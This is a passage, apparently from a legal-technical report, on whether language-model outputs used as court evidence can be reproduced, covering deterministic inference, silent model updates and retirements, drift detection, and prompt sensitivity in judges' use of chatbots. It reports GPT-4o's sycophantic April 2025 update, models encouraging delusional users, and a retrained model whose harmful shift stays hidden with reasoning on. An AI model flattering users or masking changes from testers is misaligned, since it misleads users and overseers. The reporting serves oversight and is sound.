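On a shared server, even the random draws may vary. Gond and colleagues point out that the standard sampling routine in PyTorch, the software library that many models run on, is not deterministic when a server batches requests. SGLang's developers replaced it with one that computes the draws from each request's seed.

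### Which set-ups can give identical text

The simplest option for an expert is to download a model and run it on one computer, one request at a time. The batch size then stays the same, and so does the order of addition in the routines that language models commonly use. Gond and colleagues reject running one request at a time for commercial services because it wastes most of the chip's capacity, but an expert with 200 invoices can probably wait. The expert should also switch off features that reuse stored calculations from earlier requests, because they can also change the order of addition.

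For larger jobs, two widely used open-source programs offer deterministic modes. Both modes are off by default, and they also work above temperature zero if the user supplies a seed.

The first program is vLLM. Its current documentation, *Batch Invariance*, still describes the mode as a beta. The mode runs on a range of Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips, whereas an earlier version of the page said it required recent high-end Nvidia hardware. A separate vLLM edition covers Huawei's Ascend chips. The developers have tested the mode on models including DeepSeek-R1, several versions of Llama 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The large Qwen model from the Feynman experiment is not on their list, although they say other models may work.

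The second is SGLang, whose *Deterministic Inference* describes a built-in test that runs prompts repeatedly and counts the distinct answers, of which there should be only one. An opposing expert can use this test to check a set-up before drawing conclusions from a mismatch.

Fixing the batch problem does not guarantee the same text on another type of chip or with another version of the software. Thinking Machines Lab warns that either change may alter the numbers. To reproduce an output exactly, the opposing party should therefore receive the following, along with the prompt and any hidden instructions:

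- the model files and the numerical format in which they ran
- the name and version of the program that ran them
- the type and number of chips
- the temperature, the seed and the other sampling settings
- whether a deterministic mode was on, or whether requests ran one at a time

A user of a commercial chatbot can usually supply few of these and control even fewer. The provider chooses the chips and the batches, and it can change the model without changing its name. vLLM and SGLang have deterministic modes, but the operator has to turn them on when starting the server. A customer cannot do this, though a company that hosts open models could do it for its customers.

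Software developers who pay for direct access to a provider's models may get a little more control. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has offered them a seed and a "system fingerprint", a code that helps them notice changes to the system behind the model. OpenAI promised only "mostly consistent" output. A changed fingerprint can help explain why a rerun gave different text, but it does not restore the old system.

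| Set-up | Will a rerun give the same text? |
|---|---|
| Commercial chatbot | Not reliably, and the user cannot control the server |
| Provider's model with temperature zero and a seed | Perhaps, but without a guarantee |
| Downloaded model on an ordinary server with batching | Often for the first few hundred tokens, then possibly not |
| Downloaded model, one request at a time, same chips and software | Yes, if the routines are deterministic |
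| Downloaded model in a working deterministic mode, same chips and software | Yes |
| Either of the last two on different chips | Often not in BF16, usually in FP32 |

Joshi and colleagues think the goal should be stable proportions of different answers, or a stable meaning, rather than identical text. They argue that a language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and that a system that always shows the same one hides how often the others would appear, including rare but dangerous ones.

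They are right that one answer repeated a thousand times is no evidence that the model is sure of it, but deterministic software does not require anyone to rely on a single answer. At temperature zero, it removes only differences caused by rounding. Above zero, the user can still change the seed to get different answers and reuse a seed to get the same answer again. In the earlier example of the overcharging claim, the builder's expert could first use the hotel's seed to reproduce the model's finding of 41 inflated invoices, then try a hundred other seeds to see how often the model marks far fewer.

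## Hosted models that change or disappear under the same name

Deterministic software and a saved seed help an opposing party reproduce an output only while the same model is still running. The provider of a hosted model can retrain it, rewrite its hidden instructions, move it to other chips or withdraw it, often without changing the product's name. The label "GPT-4o, April 2025" on an exhibit therefore does not identify the system that produced the exhibit.

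### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known study of such changes is now history, since OpenAI has shut down the GPT-4 versions it compared. For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the researchers gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at temperature 0.1. The revised paper covers eight tasks. GPT-4's results on seven of them were:

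| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a number is prime, correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers" (a digit puzzle), correct answers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions that it answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion-poll questions that it answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Programs that ran and passed their tests without editing | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Questions needing several look-ups, exact answers | 1.2% | 37.8% |
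| US medical licensing questions, correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |

On the eighth task, a set of visual puzzles, it improved by about 2 points.

Averages understate the change in individual answers. On the medical questions, accuracy fell by about 4 points, but 12.2% of the answers were different in June, because the new version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. Chance explains only a little of this kind of change. When the same version of GPT-3.5 answered the opinion poll twice, its answers differed on 2.8% of questions (March version) or 7.0% (June version). Between the March and June versions, 27% of its answers changed.

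The first version of the paper drew heavy criticism for its scoring. All 500 numbers in its prime test were prime, and GPT-4's accuracy on them fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* repeated this result. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), tested the model on 500 composite numbers. The March version labelled nearly all of them prime and the June version labelled nearly all of them composite, so the model's usual answer had changed but it had not become worse at arithmetic. They also objected that the paper marked programs as failures merely because the June version put formatting marks around them.

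Chen and colleagues answered both points in their revision. After they added 500 composite numbers, GPT-4 still dropped to 51.1%. Their test was easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which left out every number with a factor below 30, because many of the new composites were even or ended in 5. When they removed the extra text from the programs, GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

The study did not show a loss of capability, as its critics pointed out. That hardly matters to someone trying to reproduce an exhibit, because the exhibit records the model's behaviour, and everyone agreed that the behaviour had changed. The researchers could compare the two versions only because OpenAI offered both as snapshots, which are dated versions that developers can request by name. A user who asked for plain "GPT-4" got whichever version OpenAI was then serving.

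### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o changed several times within a week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began to replace the GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a retrained version, and finished the next day.
- Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the provider's hidden instructions to the model.
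- On Monday 28 April, it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A person who used GPT-4o on the Wednesday, the Saturday and the Monday could have received answers from three different systems.

The retrained version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. An expert who asked GPT-4o to check an opinion that weekend was probably more likely than usual to get agreement.

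OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates.

Developers can meet the same problem in the application programming interface (API), through which their software sends requests to a model. Some API names refer to the current chatbot model rather than a fixed version. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested one of these, gpt-5-chat-latest, on 14 long conversations with a simulated user who voiced delusions and conspiracy theories. In August 2025, an earlier benchmark using the same prompts had recorded about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour under that name. In October, Kirgis and colleagues found roughly the reverse. Different teams ran the two tests, which might account for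 some of the gap, but the GPT-4o equivalent scored about the same both times. OpenAI withdrew gpt-5-chat-latest in July 2026, so nobody outside the company can now repeat either test.

Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT. An opponent who reruns an expert's ChatGPT question through the API may therefore be testing a different system, even on the same day.

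### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs

A model's answers can also change when nobody has retrained it. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers degraded some answers from its Claude models. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains them, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the account:

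- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer documents. The share was under 1% at first, but it reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, after a change in how Anthropic spread requests among servers.
- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer.
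- **A lost top token.** To save time, the software used an approximate search for the likeliest tokens. Because parts of the program worked at different numerical precision, the search sometimes dropped the likeliest token of all.

The last of these could change an answer even at temperature zero. Routing was also "sticky": a user misrouted once was likely to reach the same wrong server with the next question, so three matching answers in a row could all have come from that server.

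Anthropic stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and attributed the problems to the bugs alone. An opposing party has the same difficulty whatever caused the drop in quality. Its best evidence is probably the public incident log, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), which lists the affected models and dates. If the expert recorded when the run took place, the opposing party can check whether it fell in an affected period, but cannot tell from the log whether a particular answer was affected.

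### What a dated snapshot fixes

A snapshot is meant to keep a model's weights (its parameters) unchanged, but most of the incidents above involved other parts of the system.

| Part of the system | Example of a change | Does a dated snapshot fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | OpenAI retrains GPT-4o | Yes, if the provider keeps to its word |
| System prompt | OpenAI's change of 27 April 2025 | No. A developer using the API can save the instructions that it wrote itself, but not any that the provider adds |
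| Safety filters | A filter starts to block a question that it used to let through | No, because filters can be separate programs |
| Routing | ChatGPT passes a sensitive conversation to another model, or a request reaches the wrong server | Only the choice of model, and not the choice of server |
| Numerical precision and serving software | The search that lost the top token | No |
| Retrieval and tools | A web page or database changes | No |

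For retrieval and tools, Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording the results that the model received and replaying them, instead of running the search again.

A provider that offers a snapshot promises to keep at least the weights fixed, but outsiders rarely verify this. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that third parties leave hosted models largely unmonitored, partly because a dated name suggests that nothing will change.

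Using a hosted model through a reseller makes it harder to tell whether the provider changed it. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) used the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06, accessed through a reseller, to judge other models' answers. The experiment measured how far the judge's preferences on one type of task carried over to another. The average score over eight runs was 1.176 in May 2026, but all eight runs in June scored exactly zero. Liu concluded that a silent update (a change that users are not told about) was the only plausible explanation. But when Liu tried the same snapshot through a different service on 27 June, the effect returned, with a score of 0.986. OpenAI may have changed the model and then changed it back, but it is equally possible that the first reseller supplied a different model or that the June runs failed.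 Someone who claims in court that a provider altered a model should first rule out the intermediary as the cause.

### GPT-4o's retirement and a report from May 2025

Providers withdraw models when customers move to newer ones. When OpenAI (2026) announced the end of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Lawsuits move more slowly. In a pollution case with a 2021 docket number, one expert used GPT-4o through a private server on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and the parties were still disputing her prompts in May 2026, according to the law firm Dechert.

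Suppose an expert served a report based on GPT-4o on 15 May 2025, and the other side wants to test it on 1 December 2026. Whether they can depends on how the expert accessed the model. The dates below come from OpenAI's notices and, for Azure, from Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, which tracks Microsoft's schedules.

| How the expert used GPT-4o | Withdrawal date | Time after the report | Position on 1 December 2026 |
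|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 | 9 months | Gone for 291 days |
| Azure, standard deployment | 31 March 2026 | 10½ months | Gone for 245 days |
| Azure, other deployments | 1 October 2026 | 16½ months | Gone for 61 days |
| OpenAI API, May 2024 snapshot | 23 October 2026 | 17 months | Gone for 39 days |
| OpenAI API, August and November 2024 snapshots | 14 January 2027 | 20 months | Available for 44 more days |

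Business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o a little longer inside custom versions of ChatGPT, until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. If the expert used ordinary ChatGPT, the surviving API snapshots are related to the model behind the report but are not the same model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 17 February 2026 as the shutdown date for chatgpt-4o-latest, the closest API equivalent. If the expert used Azure, the opposing side may be able to use the same dated snapshot through OpenAI until January, though on different servers and perhaps with different filters.

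Newer models may not last as long. The GPT-5 snapshot dated 7 August 2025 closes on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. Under its current policy, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for preview models. It can shorten any of these periods over safety or compliance concerns. OpenAI announced GPT-4o's January closure on 14 October 2026, only three months ahead, and a developer complained on OpenAI's forum that the closure came "without required notice".

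OpenAI emails notices to customers who are actively using a model. An opposing party that has never used it will not receive one, so its lawyers have to check the published list. They may have even less time on Microsoft's Azure, where new customers cannot start using a model after its deprecation date, but existing customers can continue until it retires at a later date. The expert may therefore be able to run the model for months after the other side has lost the chance to sign up.

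### Preserved weights

A developer can retire a model without deleting it. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, for as long as the company exists. This keeps a later rerun possible in principle but does not entitle a litigant to one. The litigant would still have to persuade Anthropic to allow a rerun or a court to order one, and someone would have to rebuild the old software needed to run the model.

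OpenAI's retirement policy contains no comparable promise. It says developers may in some cases be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date by contacting the sales team. A party that can afford this might get a working model, if OpenAI agrees. Neither company's arrangement is escrow, in which a neutral third party would hold a working copy for both sides.

### Detecting a change from outside

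If a model with the same name is still available, the opposing party needs to know whether it is the model the expert used. The simplest check is to compare the provider's labels for the original run and a new one, such as OpenAI's system fingerprint. A match is only as reliable as the provider's practice of updating the label, and the comparison is impossible if the expert did not save the original label.

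Statistical tests do not depend on the provider's label. *You've Changed* (2025) applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way of judging whether two sets of numbers come from the same source. The tester sends the same prompts on two dates and measures some feature of each answer, such as its length. For every value x, F_1(x) and F_2(x) are the shares of answers on each date that measure x or less. The test looks for the largest gap between them:

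D = max |F_1(x) − F_2(x)|

With n answers from each date, a gap of more than about 1.36 × √(2/n) would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Suppose that 40% of the answers were under 200 words in May 2025 and 50% are now, a gap of 0.10. With 100 answers from each date, the threshold is 0.19, which is too high to detect the change. With 1,000, it is 0.06, which is low enough. The method requires only text from the provider, though in large amounts.

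Checking token probabilities is a cheaper and more sensitive test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that this can detect a single step of fine-tuning, the smallest unit of further training. The method repeats a request with one token in and one token out, then averages the results to reduce the small fluctuations caused by servers. However, only some APIs return token probabilities.

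*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes how to detect model changes using only the first token of each answer. Prompts whose two most likely first tokens are nearly tied are useful because a slight change in the weights can noticeably alter how often each token appears. A thousand one-token requests cost far less than a thousand full answers.

None of these tests identifies which part of the system changed. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) shows how full token scores could help. A model computes its scores for a vocabulary of K tokens by multiplying a fixed table of weights W, with K rows and d columns, by a list h of d numbers that depends on the prompt:

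scores = W × h

Since d is much smaller than K, most combinations of scores are impossible, and the table W alone determines which are possible. If the scores for a test prompt change but are still a combination that W allows, the table is the same, and the cause may be a new hidden prompt or a partial update. If W does not allow the new combination, the provider has changed the table. The method requires scores for the whole vocabulary, but APIs that reveal probabilities usually give only the top few. The paper also warns that a provider could disguise a replacement.

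A tester also has to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), hosted models scored the same presidential actions every day in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from two runs on the same day. After 25 days, the average difference for the Gemini and Claude models was 0.46 to 0.62 points. Silent updates are one possible cause, but the order of the questions also changed from day to day, and the election campaign may have amplified the drift. Whatever the cause, an opponent who reruns a prompt a month later should expect a larger difference than the expert found between two runs on the same afternoon.

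Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a test for such drift needs calibrating like a laboratory scale. The tester first compares two samples from an unchanged model, which should show no difference, and then repeats the comparison with a model altered by a known amount. A tester who reports "no change" should also state how large a change the test could have missed. For example, a test of 300 questions has about a 5% chance of missing a change that affects 1% of verdicts.

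Kaplan's experiments on two small models also show that one setting can hide a change. He took a model that reasons before it answers and retrained it on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Its answers to the test questions shifted steadily as the harmful share grew when reasoning was off, but with reasoning on they looked normal until 90% of the training advice was harmful. An opponent who tests with a different reasoning setting from the expert's could miss a real change in the model, or mistake the effect of the setting for a change.

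Each of these comparisons needs a sample from the time of the original run, and an opponent who enters the case 18 months later cannot collect one. *You've Changed* suggests that developers could pool such samples in shared observatories. In October 2026, a developer asked on OpenAI's forum for archived outputs from a 2023 GPT-3.5 snapshot. An expert can avoid that search by asking the model a few hundred standard questions on the day of the analysis and saving the answers with the report.

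## Judges who ask a model what words mean: how wording changes the answer

Even when the provider has not changed a model, rewording a question may change the answer. This is called prompt sensitivity when the change is one of wording, order or format that should not matter. It is a particular problem for judges who ask a model what ordinary people understand by a disputed phrase, because the answer may depend on how they word the question.

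### Thirty definitions of "physically restrained"

Joseph Deleon robbed a convenience store. He pointed a gun at the cashier across the counter, took the money and left after about a minute, without touching the cashier. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence for robbery if anyone "was physically restrained". Judge Rosenbaum (2024) upheld the increase for a federal appeals court in *United States of America versus Joseph Deleon*, because the court's earlier decisions required it. All three judges on the panel thought the court had misread the phrase in those decisions.

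One of them, Judge Kevin Newsom, wrote a separate opinion about asking AI models what words mean. He had first suggested the idea earlier that year in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, an insurance case involving the word "landscaping". The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the case a "garden-variety dispute" in *11th Circuit Concurrence Makes 'Modest Proposal'*. Newsom had an extra reason to ask a model in *Deleon*, because he knew of no reputable dictionary that defines the whole phrase "physically restrained".

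Newsom asked Claude the same question twice and was surprised to get two slightly different answers. So on 9 August 2024 he asked the free versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?" ten times each. He opened a new chat each time, because he had asked Claude both earlier questions in one chat and the first exchange might have influenced the second. He printed all 30 answers in an appendix.

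The answers differed in length and examples, but Newsom found that they all shared a "common core" of tangible force, applied by bodily contact or by some object. A law clerk also ran the question once at temperature zero and got a similar result. None of the 30 answers gave a threat or a pointed gun as an example, which favours Deleon's reading of the phrase.

The differences could still matter in another robbery. Four of Claude's ten answers list blocking someone's path as a form of restraint, while none of ChatGPT's or Gemini's do. Deleon didn't block anyone's path, but robbers in other cases have. One federal appeals court upheld the longer sentence for robbers who pointed guns and blocked a victim's way, and another rejected it even though one of the robbers stood by the exit. A judge with such a case who asked Claude only once might not get an answer that mentions blocking someone's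 path.

### Are repeated runs like different speakers?

Newsom concluded that the variation was a strength. He argued that the ideal test of ordinary meaning would be to ask every speaker of American English, and that their answers would differ in the details but share a common core, much as the models' answers did.

This is a good reply to anyone who would reject a model merely because its sentences change, but it treats ten runs of one model as if they were ten people. The runs are ten draws from the same probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how much they vary. In the earlier signature example, setting the temperature to zero removed "forged" from the answers, although nobody's use of the word had changed.

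*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models' and people's answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers tended to align with people's, but they varied less and leaned towards the government and corporations. The gap was large on some questions, including one about detaining immigrants, where a model's rating was higher than a person's in about 94% of pairs.

Models may leave out a reading that one side in a case relies on, even when some human experts hold it. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how three human examiners and 26 models graded the same answers to Thai bar-exam questions. Where the grading rules left a point open, the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings. Twenty-two of the models gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none consistently adopted the minority's reading.

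*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) notes that Newsom's question assumes a single correct answer. Federal appeals courts disagree about what "physically restrained" means. By Rosenbaum's count, at least five require more than pointing a gun and giving an order, while Newsom's court and four others read the phrase broadly. The 30 answers do not show how evenly the courts were divided, though the comparison is rough because the courts were also interpreting official commentary and ruling on particular facts.

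### The same case, twenty times

Newsom asked for a definition, but when a model has to pick a winner, random variation can reverse the result. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested three models on 500 federal appeals in which one judge dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. The researchers then asked each model which party should win, 20 times per case in identical words. They set the temperature to zero and, for GPT-4o, fixed the seed.

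They called a model unstable on a case if even one of its 20 answers favoured a different party from the rest.

| Model | Cases on which it was unstable | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 of 500 | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 of 500 | 50.4% |

They tested o1 separately on 50 of the cases because its temperature was fixed at 1. The model was unstable on 14 (28%).

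These cases are hard by design, and a case can count as "unstable" without the answers splitting evenly. For GPT-4o and Gemini, a disproportionate number of the unstable cases had only one or two dissenting answers out of 20. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in any of them; the answers gave the arguments different weight. In one case about limits on commercial speech, all three models sometimes concluded that a restriction was no broader than necessary and sometimes that it was too broad.

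An opponent's better evidence is therefore a second run that reaches the opposite result through equally good reasoning, since they cannot expect to find an error in the exhibit's reasoning.

Agreement between models is weak reassurance too. Pairs of models agreed on 70% to 79% of answers, but each model agreed with the real court on only 46% to 54%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the models may agree because of similar training or a slant in the summaries.

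### The same question in other words

In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), the law professor Jonathan Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes, then measured how the probabilities of the two possible answers changed. He found models "highly sensitive to prompt phrasing", and the answers also depended on which model he used and how he extracted an answer from it.

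The five disputes came from *Generative Interpretation* (2023), in which the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman proposed that courts use models to read contracts. Choi measured relative probability, which can shift without changing which answer is more likely. If rewording moves the probability of "covered" between 60% and 95%, "covered" remains the more likely answer, but a move between 40% and 60% can change which answer is more likely.

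Choi's machine-written paraphrases also sometimes changed the wording substantially. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, avoided this by writing nine fixed formats and applying them to 138 short insurance disputes. One format asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no". Others reversed the order to "no or yes", asked whether the person was *not* covered, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered options A and B. The team tested GPT-4 and 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Each model's answer was whichever of "covered" and "not covered" had the higher probability at the first token, so random sampling did not affect the results.

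Across 15 models and 138 disputes, all nine formats produced the same judgment in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, changing "do you agree that he is covered?" to "do you agree that he is not covered?" moved the share of "covered" judgments by about 45 percentage points.

The detailed results show more consistency than the headline figure. One format asked whether the model disagreed that someone was not covered, a double negative that confuses people too. GPT-4 gave the same judgment in at least seven of the nine formats on 125 of the 138 disputes. But even after the researchers removed the four most troublesome formats, the other five agreed in only a third of combinations.

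Three models were consistent, but only because they gave the same answer to all 138 disputes in the plain yes-or-no format. They would have scored perfectly on a repeatability test like the one in *Matter of Weber*.

Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone keeps rewording a question until the model gives the answer they want. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues showed how easy this is. They made subtle changes to Newsom's own questions about "landscaping" and "physically restrained" to get the opposite judgment, and succeeded.

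Scoring methods may exaggerate how much wording changes a model's answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that some methods mark a correct answer wrong because the model phrased it differently. When another model judged the answers by their meaning, performance varied much less from prompt to prompt. Purushothama's group had checked their own method against answers they read by hand, and found the first-token method more reliable. Hua's group measured overall performance, which can stay steady while individual answers change.

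### Do the answers match what people think?

A model could give the same answer however a question is worded and still be wrong about a word's ordinary meaning. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) separates the gap in reliability from the gap in whether the method measures what it is meant to measure.

The 138 insurance disputes can be used to test whether models' answers match people's, because more than 1,300 American English speakers had already answered them, about 30 for each dispute. Purushothama and colleagues compared the share of people who said "covered" with each model's probabilities. GPT-4 came closest in the plain yes-or-no format, where its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in people's answers. Even with a cut-off tuned to those answers, it predicted the majority view in only 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always guessing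 "covered".

In one dispute, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4's answer strongly favored coverage, but only 17% of people agreed.

In *Traditional and Computational Canons* (2025), Eric Martínez got much the same result from real American cases. GPT-4 matched the majority of laypeople on 78% of his questions. He drew a more favourable conclusion, arguing that models can track lay opinion at least as well as courts do. That may justify using a model as one aid among several, but a losing party cannot tell from the answer whether their case is among the fifth or so that the model gets wrong.

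### Newer models

All the models in these experiments are now old. Purushothama's group also chose mostly models with little training beyond the initial stage on vast amounts of text, to test Newsom's argument that the amount of text makes models a good guide to ordinary usage. Their figures should not be applied to current assistants.

Work from 2026 suggests that models have become less sensitive to wording, at least those that reason before answering. Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider tested GPT-5 on similar insurance disputes in *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026). With reasoning switched on, the model was relatively robust to rewording, but its answers still did not match people's well. Arbel and Hoffman report in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) that differently trained models kept giving the same answer about a term missing from a contract across various prompts.

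Another 2026 paper, *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, is less reassuring. It reports that legal models react to superficial formatting and are overconfident when the context has been altered.

None of these studies repeated the test on 500 split appeals, so there is no current figure to compare with the 10.6% or the 50.4%. An expert who claims that a new model no longer has the problem should demonstrate this on the question in dispute, which takes a few hundred runs and perhaps an afternoon.

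### What ten matching answers prove

Suppose that a model gives a minority answer with probability q on each run. If the runs are independent, the chance that ten runs all miss it is

(1 − q)^10

To find the largest q that ten matching answers leave plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

So after ten identical answers out of ten, the model might still give a different answer 26% of the time. The limit falls slowly as the number of runs grows:

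| Matching answers in a row | Share of other answers still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For larger numbers of runs, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. The 9.5% limit for 30 answers does not apply to any one model Newsom tested, because he ran each only ten times. His runs support the common core, but a sizeable minority of each model's answers could still fall outside it.

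Running the same wording more times reduces the effect of random variation. If a model favours the landlord in 70% of runs, a single run differs from its usual answer 30% of the time. The majority of 11 runs differs about 8% of the time, and the majority of 101 runs almost never does. The majority shows only how the model usually answers that wording, not whether the answer is correct.

They do nothing about the wording. Let p_w be the probability of "covered" under wording w. As the runs accumulate, their average settles on p_w, but another wording has another p_w, and no number of runs with the first will reveal it. If these probabilities vary between wordings with a standard deviation of τ, then the average over k wordings, with n runs of each, has a standard error of about

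√(τ²/k + σ²/(kn))

where σ² is the variance from one run to the next within a wording. Only the second term shrinks as n grows. To take invented but plausible figures, let the average probability be 60% and τ be 20 percentage points, which makes σ² about 0.20. An expert who runs one wording 200 times has a standard error of about 20 points. One who runs 20 wordings ten times each does the same amount of work and has an error of about 5.5 points.

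The formula assumes a fair sample of all reasonable wordings, but no complete list of them exists. A party that writes all 20 wordings can slant every one in its favor, and the result will then look precise but be biased.

### A fairer test

The remedy is for both sides to choose wordings and exchange them before anyone runs them. The table uses invented figures to show how the results might look in a case like Deleon's, with 50 runs of each wording. Every wording ends with the question "Was the cashier physically restrained?"

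| Chosen by | Opening of the prompt | Yes | No | Cannot say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | "The gunman made sure that the cashier could not leave." | 46 | 3 | 1 |
| Defence | "The gunman never touched the cashier." | 5 | 43 | 2 |
| Court | "A robber pointed a gun at a cashier across a counter, took money and left." | 12 | 29 | 9 |

Overall, 42% of the answers are "yes", but that figure doesn't describe any of the three rows, so a judge needs to see them separately. The rows show that the answer depends mainly on which true fact comes first, so the model's answer adds little to the lawyers' arguments. If all three rows had been near 90%, the model's answer would deserve more attention.

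A full report would also include:

- several wordings from each side, with the order of the options reversed in half the runs
- any wordings that a party tried and dropped
- every answer, including refusals and "cannot say", sorted by wording and by model
- the results on similar questions that ordinary people have already answered in a survey

The parties should also agree on which question to ask the model. "What does the phrase mean?" and "Was this cashier physically restrained?" are different questions, so different answers are not necessarily inconsistent. Newsom recognised this difference and preferred to ask for a definition, because that is what he looks for in a dictionary, but he said he was open to a better question.

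He disclosed the exact question, the date, the models and every answer in the final experiment, which is more than many experts disclose. But nothing in the opinion indicates that the parties saw the answers or had a chance to propose another wording before the court published the opinion on 5 September 2024.

### Dictionaries are chosen too

Defenders of the method reply that every alternative also involves choices. Rosenbaum consulted two dictionaries in *Deleon*. One of their definitions of "restrain" was "to limit, restrict, or keep under control", which fits a cashier at gunpoint well. She reached the narrower reading by combining that definition with definitions of "physically" such as "in respect to the body". Another judge could have weighed the definitions differently. Lawyers can also ask human experts leading questions, and they choose experts partly for the answers they expect.

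Judges who rely on their own sense of the language may also overestimate how many people share their reading. *Generative Interpretation* cites research on this tendency, called false consensus bias, which affects judges as well as laypeople. A model might at least alert a judge to another reading.

Arbel and Hoffman have since produced stronger evidence. Critics had objected that no experiment could validate these methods, because nobody has an independent record of what a legal text means. To create one, Arbel and Hoffman hid a term that the parties to a real contract had negotiated, then asked laypeople, experienced lawyers and models to predict it. Laypeople were right about half the time, lawyers 59% of the time and the models 88% of the time. When the researchers reversed the direction of the surrounding terms, the models' predictions changed to match, so the models were using the text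 and not only their knowledge of typical deals.

Accuracy fell to about 60% when the parties had agreed to something unusual, though it was still higher than every human group's. Predicting a missing term is also a different task from reporting how the public uses a phrase, so the 88% figure does not apply to a case like *Deleon*.

The comparison with dictionaries is fair, but it supports disclosing the prompts. An opponent can check the same entry in the same edition and cite the few rival dictionaries. The number of possible prompts is unlimited, each takes almost no effort to try, and the rejected ones do not appear in the exhibit. Cross-examination can reveal a leading question put to a human expert, but the other side learns of a leading prompt, such as the one at issue in the 3M case, only if it obtains the prompt.

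Arbel and Hoffman want courts to treat a model's prediction as ordinary evidence that the other side can contest. They also propose "Choice of Model" clauses, in which the parties to a contract agree in advance which model to consult. That would stop each side from picking whichever model favors it, but the parties would still have to agree on the wording of the question, and they can hardly draft it before they know what the dispute will be about.

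## Experts' prompts in discovery: the Shell and 3M cases

In two American lawsuits, one side demanded the prompts that the other side's expert had given to an OpenAI model. Both disputes reached a critical point in 2026. In a case about a Shell fuel terminal in Connecticut, the expert's team had not kept a complete record of its prompts. In a case about a factory explosion in Houston, the expert handed over about 350 pages of ChatGPT conversations midway through his deposition (questioning under oath before trial).

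### How Naomi Oreskes's team narrowed Shell's documents

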